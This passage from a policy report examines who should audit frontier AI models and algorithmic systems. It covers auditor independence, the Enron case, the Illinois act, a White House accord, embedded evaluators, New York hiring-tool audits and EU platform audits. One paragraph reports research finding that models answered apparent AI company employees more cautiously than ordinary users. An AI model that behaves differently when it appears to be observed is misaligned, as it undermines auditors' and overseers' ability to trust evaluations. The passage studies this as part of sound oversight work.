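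Stein and colleagues therefore recommend different auditors for different audits. They want public bodies to take a direct part in testing models for critical risks, such as help with biological weapons, when the tests use sensitive information and "white-box" or "grey-box" access. White-box access lets the auditor study a model's internal workings, and grey-box access shows only part of them. They would leave most governance and security audits to private firms under public oversight, because other industries have established methods for this work. Private firms could also run standard benchmarks, which are "black-box" tests that need only the model's answers.

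Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors even for the deep tests. They argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists and to adapt as models change. They also worry about concentrating power, since governments already make the rules, enforce them and direct national security policy. In their plan, governments would set minimum standards for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent or misleading audits.

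Both groups would give governance audits to private firms under public supervision, but they disagree about who should test a model's most dangerous abilities. The early evidence gives some support to Stein and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues themselves report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that test models before release, found safety problems that developers then fixed. Government institutes have also been among the few outsiders to try deeper access, including access to internal documents. But a few successful tests do not prove that governments could keep up with every important model.

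### How many people a public auditor needs

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the United States would need hundreds of staff, if the risks stay high and the market stays concentrated. For each industry they compared with AI, they divided the number of public audit staff by the industry's revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024. Aviation had 1,822 public audit staff for an industry worth $63 billion, or about 29 per billion dollars. At that rate, the body auditing AI would need about 720 staff.

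Stein and colleagues call these figures rough, and some are less reliable than that suggests. The highest estimate, for nuclear cybersecurity, is based on 36 people and a market they estimate at $0.36 billion. This gives 100 people per billion dollars, but they use about 67. The low figure for company accounts includes only two SEC employees, who handle appointments to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and approve its budget. It omits the board's own staff, who inspect the audit firms. A regime of private auditors may therefore need far more public supervision than the table suggests. Stein and colleagues also admit that revenue is a doubtful guide to how many people are needed, because an industry can double its income without doubling the number of models to audit.

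For a second estimate, Stein and colleagues asked 11 specialists from AI developers, regulators, universities and non-profits how many people each part of an audit would take within one to three years, if the risks proved high. Reviewing how a developer manages quality would take one to three people two to eight weeks. Running standard benchmarks would take the same number of people one week. Four other jobs would each occupy 10 to 100 people for a month: having experts attack the model to draw out dangerous behaviour, building extra tools around the model to find its hidden abilities, studying how people interact with it, and assessing its wider effects on society.

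Together, these four jobs would take 40 to 400 person-months per model. If six developers each released three major models a year, the testing would need 60 to 600 full-time staff. It is reassuring that this agrees with the first estimate, but the agreement is loose because both ranges are so wide. The specialists made their estimates in early 2024. Since then, better automated testing could have reduced the work, and more capable models could have added to it.

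### Assigning the audits of one developer

Suppose an American frontier developer is about to release a model that is unusually good at biology, and a medical software company plans to build it into a tool that suggests diagnoses to doctors. There are good reasons to use several auditors in this case. Mökander and colleagues argue that governance, model and application audits need such different skills that one organisation may not have them all.

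The governance audit could go to a private firm. It needs people who understand how companies work and can interview staff tactfully, and existing audit firms employ many of them. A few people could also finish the job in weeks. The developer may have to hire such a firm anyway. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have voluntarily agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the auditor must receive all the materials it reasonably needs,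 including unredacted documents.

Even under these rules, an auditor may hope that the developer will hire it again next year. It would be better if a regulator chose the firm from an accredited list and the developer paid a fixed fee. Some of the work may be too sensitive for an ordinary firm. Mökander and colleagues want governance auditors to examine the safeguards on high-risk projects that a developer would rather not discuss in public. People with security clearances should do that part, either at the firm or at a government agency.

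The model audit is best divided among auditors. A government institute should test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A mistake could kill many people, the methods are not yet standard, and a detailed report of a weakness could show people how to exploit it. There are also few enough frontier developers for an agency to test their main models. If the institute lacks biologists, it can appoint outside experts. Stein and colleagues suggest a joint team that also includes senior people from the developer. The developer's people could explain how the model works but should not vote on the findings.

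The main weakness of this choice is speed. The institute would need to prepare its tests before the model arrived, or the developer might release the model before the results were ready. Foreign buyers may also doubt an American agency's findings, and joint tests with another country's institute could help persuade them. A non-profit or a private firm can run routine benchmarks of accuracy and reliability, since these need few people and no secret information. A non-profit that takes no money from AI companies would be the more credible choice if it has the skills.

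Stein and colleagues leave audits of finished products out of their study, but Mökander and colleagues suggest building them into existing checks on medical devices. The FDA would therefore audit the diagnostic tool. The agency already employs medical specialists and does not depend on the software company for work. An application auditor can usually learn enough by testing the product on cases and reading what its makers say about it, without seeing inside the underlying model. But the FDA should use patient records that the company did not supply, and include patients unlike those in the company's own tests. For other AI devices, it has largely accepted their makers' own benchmarks.

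Auditors who divide the work this way must share what they learn. If the government institute finds that the model invents plausible references when it is unsure, the FDA's reviewers need to know, because a doctor might trust a diagnosis that cites a study. The institute can pass that finding on without revealing how the model performed on weapons tests. The developer's contracts should permit this exchange from the start, since it will be harder to negotiate after an auditor has found something embarrassing.

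## Private firms hired by the company they audit

When a developer hires a private firm to audit it, the contract they sign beforehand determines much of what the auditor can find. Outsiders rarely see this contract.

### From tender to report

A frontier developer that wants a firm to confirm it has kept the promises in its published safety policy may hold a tender, in which several firms each propose a team, a timetable and a fee. Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties to the developer at this stage (*Schellman CEO*). The tender also shows the developer how demanding each firm would be. A firm that proposes to interview twenty engineers may lose to one that would read the policy and talk to two managers, and the losing firm may propose fewer interviews next time.

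The developer and the winning firm then sign an engagement letter, which is the contract for the audit. It normally covers the criteria, the fee, the deadline, the material the firm may see and the people who may read the report. It also fixes the scope, meaning which models, months and promises the firm will examine. For example, the letter might include the policy's promise to guard the model against theft but leave out its promise to pause development when safeguards are inadequate.

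During fieldwork, the auditors read documents, interview staff and repeat some of the developer's tests. If the policy requires a risk review before every release, they can list the year's releases and ask for each review with its date. They report any review dated after the release as a finding. Documents alone are seldom enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

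Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. An auditor who works only through an employee's account might therefore get slightly more cautious answers than customers do, and should also test from an ordinary account.

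The firm then usually sends the developer a draft so that its engineers can correct factual errors, such as a log that the auditors misread. The developer can also use this review to argue a "failure" down to an "area for improvement", or to claim that an awkward finding is outside the scope of the audit. Developers have legal reasons to want mild wording. The law firm Cooley warns them that audit reports may become roadmaps for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. An audit firm that keeps its first draft and a record of every change can at least show later what the developer asked for.

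Finally, the firm signs the report and delivers it to the developer. Unless the contract or a law requires publication, other people might never read it.

### What speaks for hired firms

A private firm can start within weeks, without a new law or a public budget, and can pay engineers more than most governments can. Higher pay matters because qualified people are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because it can't properly audit a role it has no expertise in. But private firms have to outbid the developers for many of these people.

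Firms can also change their methods quickly. Desai cites a joint product from AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The product combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on how a company protects the data it handles, with technical tests of AI agents and new tests every quarter. A legislature would struggle to revise its requirements that often. A firm with several AI clients can also recognise a weakness at one developer that it has seen at another, if its confidentiality agreements let it use what it learned.

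Competition among audit firms does less to improve audits when the developer buys the audit and other people rely on it. One firm might offer a ten-week audit for $2 million and another a two-week audit for $500,000. If both produce a document called an independent audit, and customers cannot tell them apart, the developer has little reason to pay for the longer one. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. The argument may be right, though firms like A-LIGN have an interest in rules that keep cheaper rivals out.

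### Narrow scope, lenient auditors and consulting

An audit by a hired firm can mislead customers even if everything in the report is true. Desai describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, does its tests properly and issues a favourable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, even if the major risks fell outside the scope. They can protect themselves only if the report lists what the audit did not cover.

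Shopping for a lenient auditor is harder to detect because the developer need not ask for leniency. It can decline to rehire a strict firm, giving a reason such as cost, and other firms will infer that strictness loses clients. Outsiders would see a change of auditor, which also happens for innocent reasons. A public explanation from the departing firm would help them tell the difference.

Consulting adds a further conflict of interest. A firm that audits safety controls it helped design is reviewing its own work, which IESBA's code calls a self-review threat. Even unrelated consulting may bring in more money than the audit. The firm then has a reason to charge little for the audit to gain access to the client, and to avoid findings that would damage the relationship.

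### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the best-known failure of a hired auditor, combined most of these problems. Enron was an energy company in Houston and by 2000 one of the largest companies in the United States by revenue. Andersen, then one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, had audited it for about 16 years. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. During the 1990s Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. Several of Enron's senior finance staff, including its chief accounting officer, had come from Andersen.

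Enron kept debts and losses out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships, some of which its own chief financial officer ran. Andersen's partners knew that the accounting was aggressive. In February 2001 a group of them discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided to stay. Carl Bass, a member of the Andersen group that advised on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's methods. In March, after Enron complained about him, Andersen took him off Enron matters.

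In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million since 1997, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Employees of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded documents about the audit. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then little of the firm was left.

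An outsider judging an audit firm's independence should ask how much the client matters to the people doing the audit, as well as to the firm. Defenders of hired auditors often argue that a large firm would not risk its reputation for one client, and Andersen as a whole did have good reason to be strict with Enron, which brought in less than 1 percent of its worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. But the partners in Houston who ran the audit had built their careers on Enron.

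Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which moved the hiring and oversight of a listed company's auditor from the managers to a committee of independent directors. The Act barred the auditor from selling the same client several other services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial systems and internal auditing. The partner in charge of an audit must step aside after five years, and a firm may not audit a company whose top finance executives worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. However, the company still pays the auditor. The audit accounted for almost half of what Enron paid Andersen, so even a ban on all the other work would have left Andersen with a large fee to lose.

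### The Illinois act

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) will require frontier AI developers to hire independent auditors to check their compliance. According to the law firm Cooley, comparable laws in California and New York require developers to disclose how they manage risk but do not require independent audits.

The audit requirement covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few causes, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model that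 evades its developer's control. Every year the developer must hire a third party to check whether it complied with its duties, including following its own framework.

The conditions on the auditor are these:

- **Interests:** Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must report its procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts among the people on the audit.
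- **Fees:** The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result.
- **Competence:** The auditor must have demonstrated that it can do the work, and must have experience of employing or contracting with specialists in the safety of frontier models.
- **Access:** The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may make the auditors read material on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

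Several of these conditions resemble the rules for company accounts, but the Illinois act lacks others that Congress introduced after Enron.

| Question | Auditors of US listed companies | Auditors under the Illinois act |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor? | A committee of independent directors | The developer, with no rule on who decides |
| May the fee depend on the result? | No | No |
| May the auditor also consult for the client? | Not in the barred services; other work needs the committee's approval | No explicit rule |
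| Must the lead auditor change? | Yes, after five years | No explicit rule |
| Who inspects the auditor's work? | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | No designated body |

The row on consulting matters most. The act does not define "financial interest". A court might decide that a $20 million consulting contract gives the auditor such an interest in the developer, or it might limit the term to shares and loans. Until the meaning is settled, a firm might be able to help a developer write its framework and then audit compliance with it.

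The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also explain the method and describe the information the auditors reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

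The developer redacts the report itself. It may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. The act entitles the two state offices only to the redacted report, so an official who suspects that a developer has hidden a bad finding by calling it a trade secret may have trouble getting the full text. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

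A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and trivial for the largest. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The act sets no penalty for an auditor that does careless work.

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, objected that no accepted standards exist for such audits. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Krywko also reports that nobody has set a standard for a rigorous AI audit. Arguably, the act requires something narrower than a judgement of whether a model is safe. Auditors can use their long-established general standards for gathering evidence, choosing samples and documenting conclusions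 to check whether a developer carried out the reviews it promised. These standards help less where the auditor must use judgement. For example, a firm can confirm that a developer reviewed its safeguards against biological weapons without knowing whether the reviewers reached the right answer.

Even if everyone agreed on standards, developers would still decide what to promise on each of the ten subjects that the act requires their frameworks to cover. A developer that promises to "consider" delaying a dangerous model can hardly break that promise, so its auditor may have to report full compliance.

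### The White House accord

Frontier developers will probably have hired auditors well before 2028. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The list of December commitments names Musk's SpaceX instead of xAI.

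Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in the two-page document:

1. The developer monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
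4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The second layer would give developers something close to the internal audit function that Schuett found missing. The fourth would give the external auditor someone to report to besides the managers whose work it examines. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

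Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality checks. An established firm like hers would meet such requirements more easily than a new one, but her criticism does not depend on her motives. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls and still say it had kept to the accord.

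The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on several. Stan reports that by 31 December each company is to hire its external auditor, form its internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

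This timetable creates two problems. A company that had not yet begun its search had four weeks to find an auditor, which favours firms it already knows and perhaps already employs as consultants. The auditor may also arrive a month before the standards it is supposed to use to judge the controls. It cannot do much auditing without those standards, and the developer may be tempted to ask it to help write them, which would be another case of self-review.

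The Illinois act lets a developer comply by following federal rules instead, but only if those rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the act's own. The accord seems too vague to qualify. If Congress or a federal agency turned it into firmer rules, their wording on auditors could also determine how strict audits are in Illinois.

### The first appointments

Anthropic already worked with outside evaluators, but it appointed its first embedded one, the consulting company Accenture, on 18 September 2026, shortly before it signed the accord. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the evaluators will attack its models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended and test their safeguards. The evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access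 comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) also names two non-profits, METR and SecureBio. METR had worked on several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, and a METR team now has employee-like access too. Anthropic mentions its pledge under the accord alongside these arrangements, so it presumably counts at least one of them towards that pledge.

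The choice of Accenture shows how hard it is to find a large firm without other ties. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An auditor that buys the product of the company it audits is closer to a second party than a third. Accenture's staff may know from daily use where the tool fails, and Accenture, as a customer, wants it to work well. But a finding that delayed Anthropic's next model could disrupt Accenture's business.

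Accenture does not depend on Anthropic for its survival. Its revenue is around $70 billion a year, so even a $200 million fee would be about 0.3 percent of that. But the work could matter far more to the people at Faculty than to Accenture as a whole, and Andersen's case is a reason to look at Faculty as well.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. Accenture appears to fail the last condition. Whether it could serve as an auditor under the Illinois act would depend on what counts as a financial interest. Anthropic would prefer the money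 to come from a pooled fund or a government, according to Stanciuc, but says neither source exists yet.

Accenture's evaluators may also grow too close to the developer they evaluate. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among a developer's employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that embedded evaluators should have the right to publish, and that the company could redact sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects the redactions to be a political and commercial matter.

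Other candidates for such work come from cybersecurity and accounting. Schellman and A-LIGN built their businesses on checking companies' security controls, while small specialists such as O'Neil's ORCAA concentrate on algorithms. The accounting firm EY, which sells both audits and consulting, has published advice for directors in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). One of its four authors is a partner in the firm's risk consulting practice. A firm can properly advise a board on how to oversee AI, but if it does so for a particular developer, it should not then audit the controls it recommended. Under the accord, only the developer and the firm would decide whether to follow that rule.

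## Hired auditors under New York and EU law

Since 2023, the law has required some companies in New York City and the European Union to hire outside auditors. Developers in Illinois will not have to do so until 2028. New York's law covers software that helps employers choose staff, and the EU's covers the largest online platforms and search engines. In both places the company chooses and pays the auditor, and many of the audit reports are public.

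### Who must hire an auditor in New York

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bans employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Enforcement began in July 2023.

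The duty falls on the employer, although most employers lease their tools from a vendor. A bank that ranks applicants with a vendor's software must make sure that someone has audited a product the bank did not build and may not be able to inspect. The vendor has no duty under the law, but it may hire an auditor and share the report with its customers. Several employers can rely on the same audit if each has given the auditor data from its own use of the tool or has never used the tool before.

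A tool needs an audit only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of human reviewers. Two employers could therefore use the same product and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets these criteria.

The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything the audit covers. They exclude anyone who has ever helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. They also exclude anyone who, at any point during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. A vendor's employee who never worked on the tool could therefore resign and audit it a week later. The audit fee evidently does not count as a financial interest.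 The rules do not mention consulting or limit how many years an auditor may serve the same client. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

### The impact ratio

The auditor must compare how the tool treats each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. The auditor then divides each group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate to get the impact ratio. The table shows three of the 14 combined groups in the city's example.

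| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino men | 205 | 90 | 43.9% | 0.84 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

For Hispanic men, the auditor divides 90 by 205 to get 43.9 percent, then divides 43.9 by 52.2 to get 0.84. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool that scores 0.4, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

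A single selection can change a small group's ratio a lot. Selecting one more Native American woman would have raised that group's ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. The rules therefore let the auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, provided the report still gives the group's numbers and explains the omission. In the city's example, this exception would remove the only ratio below 0.8.

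Many tools give each candidate a score instead of selecting anyone. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This comparison can miss a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The two rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, women are one-ninth as likely as men to get an interview.

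### Few reports and good results

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits in autumn 2023, as a job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for restaurants or warehouses.

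The employers without a report had not necessarily broken the law. One might use no such tool, another might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, and a third might be hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors told a companion research project that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding a bad result is a rational choice for an employer. A published ratio of 0.6 would be evidence for anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, whereas not publishing risks fines of at most $1,500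 a day, or about $550,000 a year, and only if the city notices.

### What the auditors said

For the companion project, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Data & Society, an American one, interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) report in *Auditing Work* that most of the auditors liked the aim of the law but did not think the law worked well.

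The auditors' main practical problem was getting data. The employer hires the auditor, but the vendor often holds the records and may refuse to share them because they are confidential. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor". Some employers had never recorded their applicants' race or sex, and wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased. New York City forbids auditors to fill such gaps by guessing, yet interviewees said some auditors inferred race and sex from names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women.

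The client can also influence the result through the choice of data. The same auditor said it would be easy to pick rows from a client's records that "would give stellar results", because the city gives almost no guidance on sampling. A reader of the audit report could not detect that the rows had been picked this way.

The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared clients for an audit, some carried out audits, some advised clients on fixing the problems they found, and some certified other people's audits. Two refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice, and said advising paid better than helping with audits. Another argued that working closely with clients had improved their data and therefore the audit. Working that closely may have had this benefit, but it also creates a self-review threat. Some employers had used another department of their own company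 as the auditor, although the city's rules plainly exclude an employer's own staff.

Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, credits the law with creating a standard test, and some auditors said it had led their clients to take more care with AI in general. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Nobody has measured how biased the human reviewers are, so it is unknown whether hiring there became fairer.

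### Checking the audits and the city

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports they obtained contained 116 audits by 11 auditors. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues counted nine low ratios out of 386, which is compatible with this result because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one places it in the 53 percent. The newer collection is also larger.

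Missing data made even the good ratios doubtful. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratios by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, and that the tool had either rejected or selected all of them.

The city's example has 250 unknown applicants. If all of them were Hispanic men whom the tool selected, the impact ratio for Hispanic men would rise from 0.84 to 1.43. If the tool had rejected all 250, the selection rate for Hispanic men would be 90 out of 455, or 19.8 percent, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.38. Under this extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios across the published audits could have been below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues made the milder assumption that the unknown applicants resembled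 the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent.

The city could have caught some of these problems but seldom checked for them. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

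The department also relied on complaints, which works poorly for this law because applicants rejected by a tool may not know that it exists. Those who did complain might not have reached the department. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, operators misrouted 75 percent of them. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

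### The EU's rules for auditors of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) links the demand for such checks to doubts about whether the platforms' own data were reliable. The auditor judges whether the company has complied with the DSA, which covers far more than AI, but many of the duties concern algorithms that recommend posts, target advertisements or remove content.

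The DSA's rules on independence are stricter than New York's. An auditor may not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. Tremau's *The DSA Audits*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, adds that no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

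These rules would stop a firm from designing a platform's risk assessment and auditing it later the same year. But the firm can still sell the platform unrelated services, such as tax advice, or audit its accounts. EY was already the financial auditor of both Meta and Google's parent company. An auditor can also grow close to a client within the ten years allowed.

### The first two rounds of audits

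EY, KPMG and Deloitte, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, did almost all of the first audits. According to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat; KPMG audited TikTok; and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports that many of these firms already had relationships with the platforms. The only smaller firms were the consultancy FTI, which X hired, and Holistic AI, which audited Wikipedia. Holistic AI had also produced a fifth of the New York reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

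Before the first reports appeared, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) warned in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* that hired auditors, including the Big Four, might cater to their clients' interests and so engage in "audit washing". Yet Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that 18 of the 19 first-year audits, all but Wikipedia's, included negative conclusions. In the second year, 19 of 23 platforms received a negative opinion, and only Stripchat, a pornographic site, received a fully positive one.

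However, a platform that fails a single obligation receives a negative opinion, even if it meets all the others. KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* (2026), which apparently counts each obligation separately, found that 72 percent of conclusions were positive in the first year and 11 percent were negative. The rest were positive with comments, meaning the auditor was broadly satisfied but wanted improvements. In the second year, the positive share rose to 79 percent and the negative share fell to 6 percent.

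Platforms may have fixed their faults, or auditors may have become more lenient. KPMG's figures are consistent with either explanation, and KPMG is one of the auditors. The results are also hard to compare across companies. Deloitte's *Internet regulation spotlight on the year 1 DSA audit outcomes* notes that platforms interpreted terms in the law differently. If an auditor accepts a platform's generous reading of a duty, the platform may pass an audit that it would fail under a stricter reading.

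### Do large accounting firms narrow the audits?

Before any of these reports were public, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) argued in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that the new laws would let traditional auditors decide much of what an audit means in practice. Researchers had spent years developing inventive ways to test algorithms, and Terzis and colleagues feared that these firms would reduce the work to a standard procedure. They expected subcontracting, tight deadlines and the firms' many other lines of business to make the audits less ambitious still.

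They were right about who would get the work, and largely right that it would become standardised. KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* (2025) found that the first reports generally had the same structure, and the DSA Observatory called them repetitive. The firms are only partly responsible, because the EU supplies a template. Standard reports also have advantages. New York's have no common format, and Gerchick's team of six spent hundreds of hours finding them and extracting the figures.

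There is some evidence that audits are becoming narrower, which would be more worrying than repetition. EY's report on Facebook described the internal processes meant to prevent advertisers from targeting people by religion or ethnicity. An auditor could also open test accounts that show an interest in a particular religion and record which advertisements appear. This would reveal a fault that the engineers had missed. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of the first reports on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, proposes auditing the algorithms to strengthen compliance.

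The clearest evidence comes from the audit of X. EY, Deloitte and KPMG had worked through an industry coalition, the European Contact Group, to establish a norm for these audits, apparently that auditors should avoid conclusions on matters the European Commission was already investigating. FTI broke with this norm when it audited X. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), FTI gave negative opinions on several such matters, including the platform's management of systemic risks. The norm is defensible, since an auditor may not want to prejudge an official inquiry. But it spares the client a damaging report and leaves readers without an independent opinion on the most disputed parts of a platform's conduct.

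X changed its auditor for the second round, while the other platforms kept theirs. This would be expected if strict auditors lose clients, but X may have had another reason. A single case cannot show that large firms are more lenient than small ones, because X may have complied less well than other platforms. Holistic AI, the other small firm, wrote the only first-year report without a negative conclusion, and its client was an encyclopedia run by a non-profit.

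Tight deadlines affect small firms too. FTI Consulting's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024) covers X's conduct up to 23 August 2024, and FTI finished the audit three days later, which left almost no time to examine the last weeks of the period. Overall, the reports support the prediction of standardisation more than the fear that large firms would find little wrong.

### Warning signs in both regimes

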